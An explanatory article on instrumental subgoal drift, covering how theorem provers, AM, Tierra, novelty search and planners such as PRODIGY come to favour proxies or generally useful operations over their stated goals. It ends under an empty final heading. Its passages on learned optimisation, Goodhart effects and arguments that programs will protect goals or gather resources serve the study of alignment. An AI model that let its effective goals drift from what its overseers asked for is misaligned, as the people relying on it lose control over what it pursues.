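# Instrumental subgoal drift: how self-modifying search departs from its stated goal

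## What are the stated goal and the effective goal of a search?

Instrumental subgoal drift is a way in which a computer program can depart from the task its designers gave it. The program works on intermediate steps because they help with the task, but over time its choices come to favour those steps whether or not they still help. The subject is part of artificial intelligence and concerns programs that search for proofs, designs, plans or other programs, especially those that can rewrite their own search rules. Anyone who claims that such a program has drifted has to know what the designers asked for and what goal the program's choices now serve. The designers' request is usually on record, but identifying the goal the choices serve is harder and takes an experiment.

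A *search* is a procedure that generates candidates and keeps, drops or extends them by some rule. A program that looks for a factor of 8,051 by trying one number after another is a search. Its *success criterion*, the explicit test or score that shows whether a candidate meets the aim, is whether the number divides 8,051 without remainder. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb about what to try next, such as starting near the square root. A search is *self-modifying* if it can change its own rules, code or parameters, for instance by deleting that heuristic after a run of failures.

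Large tasks break up into *subproblems*, parts that a program can work on separately. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a system that builds houses. Designing the stairs is a subproblem. Finishing the stairs is a *subgoal*, pursued because it helps to reach another goal, and the house is the *final goal*, pursued for its own sake.

The *stated goal* of a search is the aim its designers wrote into it, gave it as an instruction or had in mind. Its *effective goal* is the outcome its choices favour. The evidence for an effective goal is what does and does not change the program's behaviour.

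### The theorem prover and the swap test

Suppose a mathematician gives a program some axioms and a theorem to prove. The program derives lemmas, which are intermediate results. Its heuristics reward useful lemmas by giving them credit whenever a later derivation uses them, and the program spends its time extending the lemmas with the most credit. The stated goal is a proof of the theorem, but the theorem isn't part of the credit rule, so it may not influence the program's work.

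To test whether the stated theorem is guiding a search, we can give the same program the same axioms and a different theorem, then compare which lemmas it derives and in what order. If the lemmas and their order are the same, the theorem is not guiding the search, and the effective goal would be better described as something like "lemmas that other lemmas use".

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the idea behind this test. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose differently if its choices had different effects. Its smallest example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. Ice makes the mouse slip in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the odds on the cheese are reversed, a mouse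 that can learn of the change starts going left, which is evidence that it had been going right to get the cheese. A rock that happens to block a water pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it does not adapt when the pipe gets wider.

Past success alone cannot show whether a search is pursuing its stated goal or a different one that has led to the same actions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical program that learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. In these mazes, a program trying to reach a door would make the same moves as one trying to reach something red, so a perfect score is equally good evidence for both goals. Telling them apart requires a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

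Real theorem provers closely resemble the imagined one. The most successful ones for first-order logic work by contradiction. They add the negation of the theorem to the axioms, break everything up into logical statements called clauses, and combine clauses until they derive a contradiction. At each step, a heuristic picks the next clause to work on. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) explains that a heuristic is necessary because the ideal choice, which would almost eliminate the search, is intractable to compute.

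With one strong standard setting, the prover E picks ten clauses for their shortness and then one for its age. Neither property refers to the theorem, and Schulz (2026) points out in *Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness* that the underlying calculus also treats clauses from the theorem and clauses from the axioms alike. With this setting, E solved 8,600 of 19,351 benchmark problems, using 60 seconds of processor time on each. Schulz then changed how E measures length, so that a variable-free expression from the theorem counts as one symbol wherever it appears. Clauses containing these expressions then count as shorter and are picked sooner, and E solved 9,010 problems. A variant that adds definitions abbreviating these expressions to the problem itself solved 9,386, but Schulz suspects that the extra definitions also help in some other way. The gain of 410 problems, about 5%,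 is therefore the cleaner estimate of the effect of this kind of steering. Jakubův and Urban (2016), in *Extending E Prover with Similarity Based Clause Selection Strategies*, had earlier steered E in a different way, with heuristics that prefer clauses similar to the theorem.

So the theorem's influence on the search can vary. Even under the standard setting, a new theorem adds a few clauses to the pool and changes some of the work. A heuristic that doesn't take the theorem into account can still be useful, because the program stops only at a contradiction, and if the axioms are consistent, every contradiction must depend on the theorem. This success criterion keeps the result tied to the stated goal even when the heuristic departs from it, though the search then takes longer.

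LEGO-Prover is closer to the imagined program in another respect, because its language model writes proofs and adds lemmas to a growing library. According to *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), its logs contain over 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 reached the final solving step and only one appeared verbatim in two solutions. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) also looked for looser reuse, in which the model copies a fragment with small edits, and found evidence that LEGO-Prover uses lemmas but none that it reuses them. These counts show that a program can produce many lemmas without producing the reusable kind that a library is for. They are not a swap test, though, because a lemma tailored to one theorem would never recur, yet it would be a sign of strong steering. *DreamProver* (2026) describes a newer system that prunes and merges its lemmas as it goes, and claims that the resulting library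 helps with later theorems.

### Limits of the swap test

Swapping the goal shows whether it steers the search only if the swap takes effect. Psychologists run a similar test when they train an animal or a person to respond for a reward, devalue the reward, and watch whether the responses stop. Responses that continue count as habit. Two earlier studies fed people one of two foods until they were sated, and most kept pressing the key for that food after as little as one day of training. The researchers concluded that habits form fast. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps for later. They replaced it with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss, and most of their 107 participants adjusted. Habit-like pressing was more common where the devaluation had worked less well,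 and among people who had misunderstood the instructions. Similarly, a theorem prover that never loaded the new theorem would keep working as before, and it would be wrong to conclude that theorems do not steer it.

A fair test also needs theorems whose proofs have little in common. Two theorems about the same axioms may well need the same lemmas, and then the search is right to do the same work after the swap.

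Whether something counts as an agent also depends on what we include in the system. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater someone rewires to cool the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so by their definition it is not an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. The same is true of most programs that learn by trial and error and then stop learning, when they are considered together with their training. Similarly, a lemma heuristic might take no account of the theorem at hand, even though programmers tuned it for years on theorems of that sort.

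*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues, more generally, that any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal, even a rock rolling downhill, and that whether the description is meaningful depends on a reference point whose choice is nearly always arbitrary. This objection weakens one half of the test. A program's preference for well-used lemmas doesn't prove that they are its one true goal, and a different set of swaps might suggest a different description. One would at least want to change the credit rule too and see whether the program's choices change with it. The objection has less force against the negative half of the test. If a fair swap of the theorem leaves the program's choices unchanged, they don't depend on the theorem, however one describes the rest.

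### Four sources of a gap

The stated goal and the effective goal can differ because someone misstated the goal. If the mathematician leaves out a condition, the program proves the formula she typed instead of the theorem she had in mind. The swap test will not reveal this error, since the program follows every formula it gets. Only a comparison with her intention will reveal it. Hubinger and colleagues call the corresponding problem in machine learning *outer alignment*, the task of closing the gap between the score that guides training and what the programmers intended.

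In other cases the program *scores a proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the goal. For example, nobody knows how to measure how close an unfinished proof is to completion, so the credit rule counts how often later derivations use a lemma.

A search can keep pursuing a subgoal after the main goal no longer requires it. Suppose a program tries to prove a lemma because a theorem would follow from it, then finds another way to prove the theorem but keeps working on the lemma. The program was right to start on the lemma, but nothing made it stop. Demski and Garrabrant write that a subgoal should "point back" to the main goal, so that a subsystem in charge of stairs deals with stairs only in the context of houses. They add that this is hard to arrange, because a subproblem that included the whole goal would no longer be a smaller problem.

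Finally, a *self-modification* can change what the goal does in practice. The program rewrites its credit rule to run faster, and the new rule omits the old rule's comparison with the theorem. The theorem stays in memory unchanged, but it no longer affects what the program derives.

These sources combine easily, most of all when a proxy is used to decide which self-modifications to keep. *Goodhart's law* describes what happens to a proxy under such pressure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, which the count of later uses can illustrate. In the *regressional* case, the count is real usefulness plus noise, so the lemmas with the highest counts are also the luckiest. If the two parts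 are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of a lemma's lead over the average is expected to be luck. In the *extremal* case, the lemmas with very high counts, such as trivial identities that every derivation cites, differ in kind from those on which the measure seemed to work. In the *causal* case, the program cuts its derivations into tiny steps, which raises the counts without bringing the theorem any closer. In the *adversarial* case, another party with its own goals responds to the measure, as in the story, possibly a legend, of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact measure is subject to the regressional effect. Discounting high scores corrects the overestimate but adds no information about which lemmas are good.

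### Programs with and without an explicit goal

Some claims about drift assume that the program contains a representation of its goal and uses it. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word *optimizer* for such systems, which search through possibilities for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a way to keep water in. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is enough for that. *Searching for Searching for Search* expresses more doubt. Its definition of search includes procedures that repeatedly halve a set of options or adjust a single option, and many procedures that fit the definition imply no overall goal. The theorem prover combines an explicit test for a finished proof with heuristics that represent no goal.

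The distinction affects how widely some well-known arguments apply. Stephen Omohundro's essay on the drives he expects in advanced AI argues that later modifications are unlikely to preserve objectives that are only implicit in a program's structure, so systems will come to make their objectives explicit. The opening post of *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, accepts this for a system built around a goal, but argues that one cobbled together from "shallow insights" has no particular reason to stabilise anything. One reply observes that chess programs have a simple goal and play at a superhuman level, yet show none of the predicted behaviour. Others answer that chess programs are too narrow to test the prediction. On either view, the argument that a program will protect its goal applies only to programs that evaluate changes to themselves against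 that goal.

The swap test doesn't need this assumption, because it tests only what the choices depend on. Goodhart's law requires a measure and some pressure on it, and both can exist in a program that doesn't represent a final goal. A subgoal can also persist after it stops serving its purpose, whether or not the program represents a final goal. If the program has no explicit goal, however, "drift" can only mean that its choices depend less on the stated goal than they used to, and the program may contain no record of that goal.

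## What does a search do when it has no test for success?

A maximiser is a program that scores each possible action by how good its result would be and takes the action with the highest score. The rule that assigns the scores is its *utility function*. One contributor to *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* imagined a self-improving maximiser whose utility function was still a "blank slate", and expected it to do nothing.

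With a blank utility function, every action gets the same score, so all actions tie for best, including doing nothing. The program's behaviour then depends on how its code breaks ties. A common routine returns the first of the tied items, so the program would keep doing whatever its programmer happened to list first. It would stay idle only if idleness came first in the list, or if the programmer had required an action to score above zero.

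A programmer can also easily steer such a program by accident. Suppose the programmer subtracts a millionth of a point for each second of computer time, to discourage waste. This penalty would rarely matter in a program with a real goal, but here it is the only difference between one action and another, so the program will always choose the action that uses the least computer time.

Even without a success criterion, a working search usually needs a *generator* to produce candidates, an *ordering* to decide which one comes next, a *pruning rule* to discard some, and a *stopping rule*. Each of these favours some candidates over others, and together they can act as an unstated criterion.

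### A theorem prover without a theorem

Without a theorem to prove or a check for a finished proof, the theorem prover from the previous section still has its axioms and goes on deriving lemmas.

Without a test for success, the generator alone can determine most of what a program derives. Suppose that in every round each lemma about sums yields two more about sums, while each lemma about primes yields one more about primes. Starting with one lemma of each kind, the program has 59,049 lemmas about sums and 1,024 about primes after ten rounds. If it then picks lemmas at random, about 98% of its picks will be about sums, although nobody told it to favor them. When a language model proposes the lemmas, as in LEGO-Prover, the generator also reflects the model's training text, so statements resembling textbook mathematics are likely to come up more often.

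The ordering determines which lemmas the program spends its time on. A program that always extends its shortest lemma may never get to a long one, which is one reason E takes one old clause after every ten short ones. The credit rule has a stronger effect because credit leads to more credit. A lemma that happens to be used early gains credit, so the program extends it, and those derivations count as further uses. Two equally good lemmas can end up with very different amounts of credit just because the program used one of them first.

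Eventually memory fills up and the program has to delete something. If it deletes lemmas that have gone unused for an hour, it loses those that would have been useful only at the end of a long proof. Keeping everything has drawbacks too, as LEGO-Prover's 20,000 rarely reused lemmas suggest. DreamProver does prune, so it needs a rule for which lemmas to keep, and that rule becomes its working definition of a good lemma.

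With no proof to find, the program stops when time runs out or somebody interrupts it. A time limit makes the program more likely to find results that are quick to derive. If the mathematician stops the program when she sees something she likes, her taste is the test for success, and anyone who hears only about that result will think the search was more purposeful than it was.

### AM and the pursuit of interesting mathematics

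Douglas Lenat built a program called AM that worked much like this at Stanford in the 1970s. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes how the program began with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union and equality. Each concept had about two dozen slots for examples, definitions, generalisations and the like, and most of the slots were blank. About 250 heuristics suggested which slots to fill and which new concepts to define. The program had no target theorem and no means of proving one, and Lenat gave it no information about numbers.

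AM put the suggestions on an agenda, a list of tasks with rated reasons for doing each one. To calculate a task's priority, it took the square root of the sum of the squared ratings, so reasons rated 100, 100 and 200 gave about 245. It then multiplied this by a weighted average of the worth of the kind of action, the slot and the concept, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. AM worked on the task with the highest priority, added any new tasks that came up, and repeated the process. The formula did not refer to any result that Lenat wanted. He described AM's "sole aim" as maximising the interestingness of its own activities, and noted that it could never succeed or fail in any absolute sense. Runs ended when AM ran out of memory, after a couple of hours of processor time.

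AM got from sets to arithmetic in small steps. It looked for examples of equal sets and found few, so it applied a heuristic that weakened the definition of equality. One weaker version was "has the same length", which led to the natural numbers. AM then arrived at multiplication by four different routes, and this coincidence raised the worth it assigned to multiplication. Reversing multiplication gave the divisors of a number. Another heuristic directed AM to extreme cases, and the numbers with the fewest divisors, apart from the trivial cases, are the primes. AM then conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

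AM defined about 200 concepts. Lenat judged about 130 of them acceptable and about two dozen significant, and called the other 60 or 70 "real losers". AM rated composition (applying one function after another) as interesting and began composing it with itself. Lenat added a heuristic against such repetition, which stopped most of it.

AM also went against Lenat's preferences by studying numbers with unusually many divisors. Lenat thought them a waste of time compared with primes, but AM followed its heuristics, which supplied several reasons to continue. It found a regularity in these numbers that was new to Lenat, though the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had published it in 1915. AM was still not independent of Lenat's knowledge, since he acknowledged that he might have unconsciously built a path to results he already knew into the heuristics, and most of AM's successes were results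 of that kind.

Lenat also altered AM to see which parts it depended on. Each concept started with a worth between 100 and 600. When he set them all to 200, AM made mostly the same major discoveries in the same order, but took about three times as long and spent long periods on unproductive tasks. Picking at random among the top 20 tasks also slowed it about threefold. In the most extreme version, he set every starting worth to 200, kept every task on the agenda however low its priority, and picked among all of them at random. AM slowed at least a hundredfold and produced mostly useless concepts. It evidently didn't depend on finely tuned numbers, but did depend on some combination of ordering and pruning. Lenat removed both at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

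AM stored its concepts as short pieces of code in the programming language LISP and made new ones by modifying the code. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, concluded that this crude method had found so much only because LISP and mathematics are closely related, so a small change to the code for one useful concept often produced another. On this account, much of what looked like good judgement in AM came from the way it generated concepts.

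The same account helps explain why AM stalled. Its performance declined as it moved away from its starting concepts, because heuristics written for sets were less useful for primes. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, wrote that AM was limited because it couldn't find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat tried to fix this in his next program, Eurisko. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

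### Tierra and the survival of copies

Lenat wrote down what should count as interesting, but the biologist Thomas Ray gave his search no such criterion. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and let occasional errors change the copies. Programs that imitate evolution usually have a *fitness function*, a score that decides which candidates survive. Ray wrote none, because he expected freely evolving programs to discover "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of".

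The implicit fitness function came from the rest of the system. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported in 1992 that a "time slicer" gave out computer time evenly and a "reaper" removed the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. A line of programs could therefore last only if its members made copies before the reaper removed them. Longer programs take longer to copy, so with equal shares of time, a program half as long can make about twice as many copies.

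Parasites soon appeared. These programs lacked copying instructions of their own and ran a neighbour's instead, which let them be shorter. Tierra's rules allowed this. Only the program itself could write in its block of memory, but a jump instruction searched outwards in both directions for the nearest matching pattern, which could lie inside another program. Ray also reports programs that were immune to parasites, others that exploited the parasites, and cooperating groups with cheats among them. He hadn't asked for any of these, but each was a way of leaving more copies under the rules he had set.

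Tierra eventually ran short of new forms as well. Lehman and Stanley (2011) point out in *Abandoning Objectives* that it and similar systems all have this problem, and they propose rewarding novelty directly.

### Novelty search in a maze

Lehman and Stanley's algorithm, *novelty search*, evolves small neural networks that steer a simulated robot. In their maze experiments, it describes each robot's behaviour by the place where the robot ends up. A robot scores well if it stops far from where others have stopped:

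$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the new robot's end point, and $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest end points among those of the current robots and an archive of earlier robots that were novel when they appeared. Robots with high scores produce the next generation. For comparison, Lehman and Stanley also ran the same evolutionary program with scores based on how close a robot ended to the goal, and with random scores.

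| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average and the search for closeness needed 56,334. The hard maze has dead ends that bring a robot close to the goal in a straight line, so the search for closeness keeps breeding robots that go there, even though the way through first leads away from the goal. Novelty search stops favouring robots that end up in a dead end once a few have stopped there.

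This search still has a success criterion, since the program checks whether a robot has reached the goal and stops if one has. As in the theorem provers, the stated goal determines when the search ends but does not guide it. The robots also carry sensors that point towards the goal, so their inputs include information about it.

Novelty search also depends on how its designers define a behaviour. Recording where each robot ends up suits a task whose goal is to reach a place. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in quite different parts of the maze counted as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Recording up to 200 positions along each robot's route did not significantly harm performance, although it allowed for vastly more behaviours.

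The maze's walls also helped the search by limiting where a robot could go. With two of them removed, a robot could always reach somewhere new by heading into the empty space outside, without learning anything about mazes. Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search is no panacea and that it suits problems where the surroundings limit what a candidate can do.

### Curiosity, noise and empowerment

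A program that learns as it goes can also reward itself for gaining information. One kind of *curiosity reward* is based on prediction error, on the theory that a program has something to learn where it predicts badly. Suppose a program can watch either a lamp that alternates between on and off or a fair coin that is flipped repeatedly. Each time, it assigns a probability to the outcome and receives the square of its error as a reward. The reward starts at 0.25 for both, because the program can only guess one half. Once it learns the lamp's pattern, its error there falls to zero. One half remains the best prediction for the coin, so that error stays at 0.25 and the program ends up watching the coin.

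This can happen without randomness. A theorem prover rewarded for surprise could keep calculating digits of π. The digits follow from the definition of π, but the prover has no better way to predict them than to calculate them.

Rewarding *learning progress*, the rate at which performance improves, removes this attraction. The coin then yields no reward, and the lamp yields some until the program has mastered it. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Molinaro, Colas and colleagues cite a series of systems in which learning progress keeps artificial agents from wasting time on goals that noise makes impossible.

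Measures of learning progress can also miss progress that doesn't improve performance. Someone trying the combinations of a lock fails every time until the last, even though each failure rules out a combination. Molinaro and colleagues suggest that people keep track of this hidden progress. They had 175 participants choose which potions to learn to make in an online game, where a simple potion had 12 possible recipes. After three different recipes fail, a quarter of the possibilities have been ruled out, but the success rate is still zero. A model based on the number of untried recipes explained people's choices better than one based on measured improvement. A prover working on an open problem usually can't track progress this way, because it has no short list of possibilities to rule out.

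*Empowerment* rewards a program for having influence over what happens next. It is the maximum mutual information between the program's actions and the states that follow:

$$E(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Mutual information, $I$, measures how many bits one learns about the later state $S'$ from knowing the action $A$. The maximum is over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the actions available in the current state $s$. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states within reach, so a corridor with eight open doors gives 3 bits and a corridor with two gives 1.

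The mouse from the previous section can choose left or right, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment on dry ground. When ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time, its empowerment drops to about 0.19 bits. A coin that the mouse can't affect adds no empowerment, so maximising empowerment doesn't draw it to that kind of noise, as curiosity does. Empowerment also doesn't depend on where the cheese is, so a mouse that maximised it would look for dry ground and open doors and might never eat. The same preference for open options appears in theorems about subgoals that are useful for many different goals.

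### Do these searches pursue anything?

A sceptic can say that programs like these merely wander. The objection that one can describe anything as having a goal also applies here. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion concluded from it that calling a program an optimiser does not help predict what it will do. Another replied that such descriptions can be useful, because describing water as moving downhill lets us predict that it will later be lower down.

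The blank maximiser is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' stricter definition, because it takes the first action on its list whatever that action leads to.

AM does better. When Lenat gave its concepts the wrong worths, AM explored the overrated ones and then moved on, and the worths of the underrated ones rose once it explored them. Most worths ended up close to their values in the original run. This is good evidence that AM was following its heuristics' criteria for interestingness and not just its starting numbers.

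It is much weaker evidence that AM was pursuing arithmetic. Lenat once deleted the concept of equality, which AM had used to get to numbers. AM found no other route and spent the run on dull variations of sets and lists. We might expect a program pursuing numbers to look for another route, though AM's remaining concepts may have offered none. The simpler reading is that the interesting tasks happened to lead to numbers.

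Lenat's experiments also suggest some caution about judging a search's purpose by watching it. When AM picked at random among its top 20 tasks, it still made its discoveries, though at a third of the usual speed. But it kept dropping topics halfway and returning to them later, and Lenat found the sequence far less rational. Someone watching would have thought AM more badly damaged than it was.

The comparison with random scores is the best evidence that novelty search does more than wander. On the hard maze, novelty search succeeded 39 times and the version with random scores succeeded 4 times, and the two differed only in how they scored the robots. The maze with missing walls showed that novelty search was searching for new end points.

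Tierra is harder to judge because no part of it compares results and chooses among them. Its programs copy themselves, and a routine called the reaper removes some. Short parasites may thrive because they copy faster. One could test this explanation by giving longer programs proportionally more computer time, which should remove most of the parasites' advantage if the explanation is right.

Some of these searches do pursue something, in the limited sense that they favour certain outcomes and adjust when their steps lead elsewhere. But AM always just took the most promising task on its list. It didn't work out which tasks would lead to more interesting ones later, or how to get more memory so that it could continue. Arguments that a program will gather resources to reach its goal assume that it plans ahead in this way, and a program can prefer interesting tasks without doing so.

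## Why does work on subproblems favour generally useful operations?

Unlike AM, a program with a hard goal usually has to break that goal into subproblems, and it then spends nearly all its time on them. What it learns and which methods it keeps therefore depend mostly on the subproblems. A *generally useful operation* is a step, such as saving time, gathering information or freeing memory, that helps with many subproblems. Programs that work on subproblems tend to favour such operations, often for good reasons.

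### One method for every subproblem

*General-purpose search* takes a description of any problem from a wide range and returns a plan for solving it. A route planner is a limited example because it accepts any start and destination on its map. A program that has only memorised the route from Paris to Lisbon does not count, because it can solve only one problem.

The method can call itself because it accepts any problem in its range. To get from Paris to Lisbon, a planner might pick Madrid as a halfway point and run the same method once for Paris to Madrid and once for Madrid to Lisbon. The first run might split its problem again at Bordeaux. When the pieces are short enough, the planner solves them directly, joins the solutions, and checks that the result leads from Paris to Lisbon. If Madrid turns out to be a poor choice, it tries another city.

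The run for Bordeaux to Madrid receives only those two names, so it would do the same work if the traveller were going on to Seville instead of Lisbon. The planner chose this subproblem to reach Lisbon and would have chosen a different one for Warsaw, so this isn't drift, even though this part of the search would seem unaffected by the goal in the swap test.

Heuristics carry over between problems in much the same way. One way to make a heuristic is to drop a constraint and solve the easier problem. If cars could leave the road, the shortest route would be a straight line, so a route planner can use straight-line distance to guess which cities are worth trying first. The accuracy of the guess depends much more on the terrain than on the destination. It works for most pairs of cities but fails in places like Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, where the straight line leads into dead ends. A*,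 the standard route-finding algorithm, gets around such dead ends by adding the distance already covered to the straight-line estimate and switching to another branch when the total gets too high.

Many subproblems also face the same shortages. A firm that is short of cash will check prices first whether it is buying a lorry or renting an office, and a program that is short of memory will run out on one subproblem after another. Anything that eases a shortage helps with all the subproblems it affects. Solutions can also be reused. For example, a planner that stores its route from Bordeaux to Madrid can use it for many trips into Spain and Portugal.

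The advantage grows with the number of runs. A method that splits every problem in two, ten levels deep, runs 2,047 times. Saving one second per run saves 34 minutes in total, and a trick that works in only one run would have to save 34 minutes in that run to match that. So a program that can improve itself has good reason to start by improving the operations that every run uses.

### Credit by frequency

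Suppose a search has worked on 100 subproblems, and that operation A saved 10 minutes on each of 80 of them, or 800 minutes in all, while operation B saved 90 minutes on each of three others, or 270 minutes. A credit rule that adds up the time saved will rank A first. If the program has room for only one operation, it will keep A. If it divides its effort in proportion to credit, it will put about 75% into extending A and 25% into extending B.

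If the program has to solve all 100 subproblems one after another, this ranking is right. But the stated goal may depend only on the three that B helps with, and the other 97 may have been guesses about what might be needed. In that case, A has contributed nothing to the goal, but the program still ranks it first.

The ranking can be wrong even when the goal requires solving all 100 subproblems. If 100 computers each work on one at the same time, the job finishes when the last subproblem is solved. If the three subproblems that B helps with take the longest, only B makes the job finish sooner.

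Counting savings only on subproblems that the goal depends on would address this, but those subproblems usually can't be identified until the search has finished. A theorem prover can trace a completed proof backwards to find the lemmas it used, but until then it has to rely on a proxy such as the number of later uses.

### The cost of remembering

Steven Minton's *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving* (1985) describes MORRIS, a program that saved a fragment of an earlier plan if it used the fragment often or if the fragment helped with a difficult subproblem. Operation A would meet the first condition and operation B the second.

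Minton's later work used PRODIGY, a planner for small artificial worlds such as a table with blocks to stack. PRODIGY learned *control rules* for selecting, preferring or rejecting options. Chaudhry and Holder give an example in *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*. If block X has to end up on Y, and Y on Z, the planner should put Y on Z first, because otherwise it has to undo its work on X. PRODIGY derived such rules by explaining why a choice had succeeded, failed or interfered with another goal.

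The planner also has to spend time checking whether its rules apply. As Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, put it, the total benefit of applying the knowledge must outweigh the total cost of testing whether it applies. Minton turned this into a measure of a rule's worth:

$$\text{utility}=(\text{average saving}\times\text{frequency of use})-\text{average matching cost}$$

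The average saving is the average time a rule saves when it applies. The frequency is the probability that the rule applies when the planner tests it. The matching cost is the average time the test takes, whether or not the rule applies.

Suppose operations A and B each take 3 minutes to test. A saves 10 minutes on 80% of subproblems, so its utility is 8 − 3 = 5 minutes per subproblem. B saves 90 minutes on 3% of them, so its utility is 2.7 − 3 = −0.3 minutes, and a program using Minton's measure would delete it. Over 100 subproblems, testing B takes 300 minutes and using it saves 270, so deleting it does save time. But if the goal depends on the three subproblems where B helps, the program has deleted the only operation that helped with them.

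Minton found that learned rules could slow a planner down, because the time it spent testing them outgrew the time they saved. Researchers came to call this the *utility problem*. In a review of Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, Zito-Wolf (1991) reports that the planner PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules, it ran two to three times faster in three test worlds, where the tasks were stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. That was close to the gain from hand-written rules. Filtering the rules and rewriting them so that they took less time to test were both critical to the result.

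Chaudhry and Holder measured how the number of times a program tried to match one expression with another changed as it learned control rules. The program answered queries by chaining rules from a database. In one artificial database, only one rule could ever apply to a given goal, so there was no choice for control rules to guide, and learning them only increased the number of match attempts. In a database where most rules had competitors, the number first fell and then rose again. Fewer than five training examples were enough to reach the lowest point.

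Control rules can also be too general. Chaudhry and Holder describe how a program may soon have a control rule recommending every rule in its database. It then searches much as it did before it learned anything, but with extra rules to check. So wide applicability doesn't make an operation useful unless the operation also helps the program choose.

### Errors in measuring usefulness

PRODIGY estimated a rule's saving roughly, working it out from a single example and assuming the same saving every time the rule applied. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, point out that it also treated rules as if they did not affect one another. Suppose two rules each steer the planner away from the same ten-minute dead end. Either rule alone saves ten minutes, but both together still save only ten, not twenty. According to Gratch and DeJong, these simplifications could lead PRODIGY to choose rules that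 made it up to ten times slower than before learning.

Their own program, COMPOSER, tries out each new rule before adopting it. It records where the rule would have applied without letting it affect the search, then calculates how much time the rule would have saved and subtracts the time spent testing it. It adopts a rule only when the evidence of a benefit is statistically strong. After each adoption, it discards the statistics on the remaining candidates, because a rule's value depends on which rules the planner already has.

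COMPOSER did better than every alternative Gratch and DeJong tried in three test worlds. In one of them it adopted no rules, apparently because none would have helped. The drawback of this caution is that COMPOSER has to test candidate rules during training without getting any benefit from them.

Even a perfect measurement of time saved may measure the wrong thing. COMPOSER's measure weights each problem by how often it comes up, and Gratch and DeJong note that a higher score does not guarantee a faster solution to any particular problem. This suits designers who want good average speed, but if they mainly care about one hard problem, average speed is a proxy, and practice on common problems may do little for the hard one. Chaudhry and Holder add that rules learned from one mix of problems can make performance worse on another.

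Stored knowledge can also make answers worse. Tambe and Rosenbloom, in *On the Masking Effect*, describe how a learned shortcut can keep a program from finding a better solution that its original knowledge would have produced. For example, the route planner might first plan a trip from Bordeaux to Madrid while a mountain road is closed, and store the detour. It would then return the detour at once and never look for the shorter route, even after the mountain road reopens. The stored route would still score very well if it were judged by planning time saved.

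### Skill libraries in language-model agents

The same trade-offs apply to *language-model agents*, systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, often with software tools. Some of these agents keep a library of *skills*, procedures written as text or code that they can retrieve for later tasks. In Minton's terms, the saving is the work a skill spares the agent, and the matching cost includes finding and reading the skill. The agent also spends effort writing the skill in the first place.

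LEGO-Prover's library of lemmas is one such case. *LLM Library Learning Fails* looked for reuse and also compared LEGO-Prover with simply prompting the language model for proofs. LEGO-Prover's advantage vanished once the comparison accounted for the computation used. This closely resembles the utility problem, although here much of the computation goes into building the library. But LEGO-Prover is only one system. PRODIGY needed its filter to benefit from what it learned, and the claims for DreamProver, which prunes and merges its lemmas, suggest that a better-managed library may likewise be worth the computation it takes.

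Pruning by use, where an agent keeps the skills it retrieves most often, would bring back the problem of operations A and B. A skill for reading files would be kept because almost every task involves files. A skill for recovering a damaged database might be used only once a year, even if it is the one the agent's owners most need. An agent that tracked which skills made the difference between success and failure would be less likely to delete the database skill, but it would need many more tasks to learn the value of a rare skill than that of a common one.

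### Investing in speed

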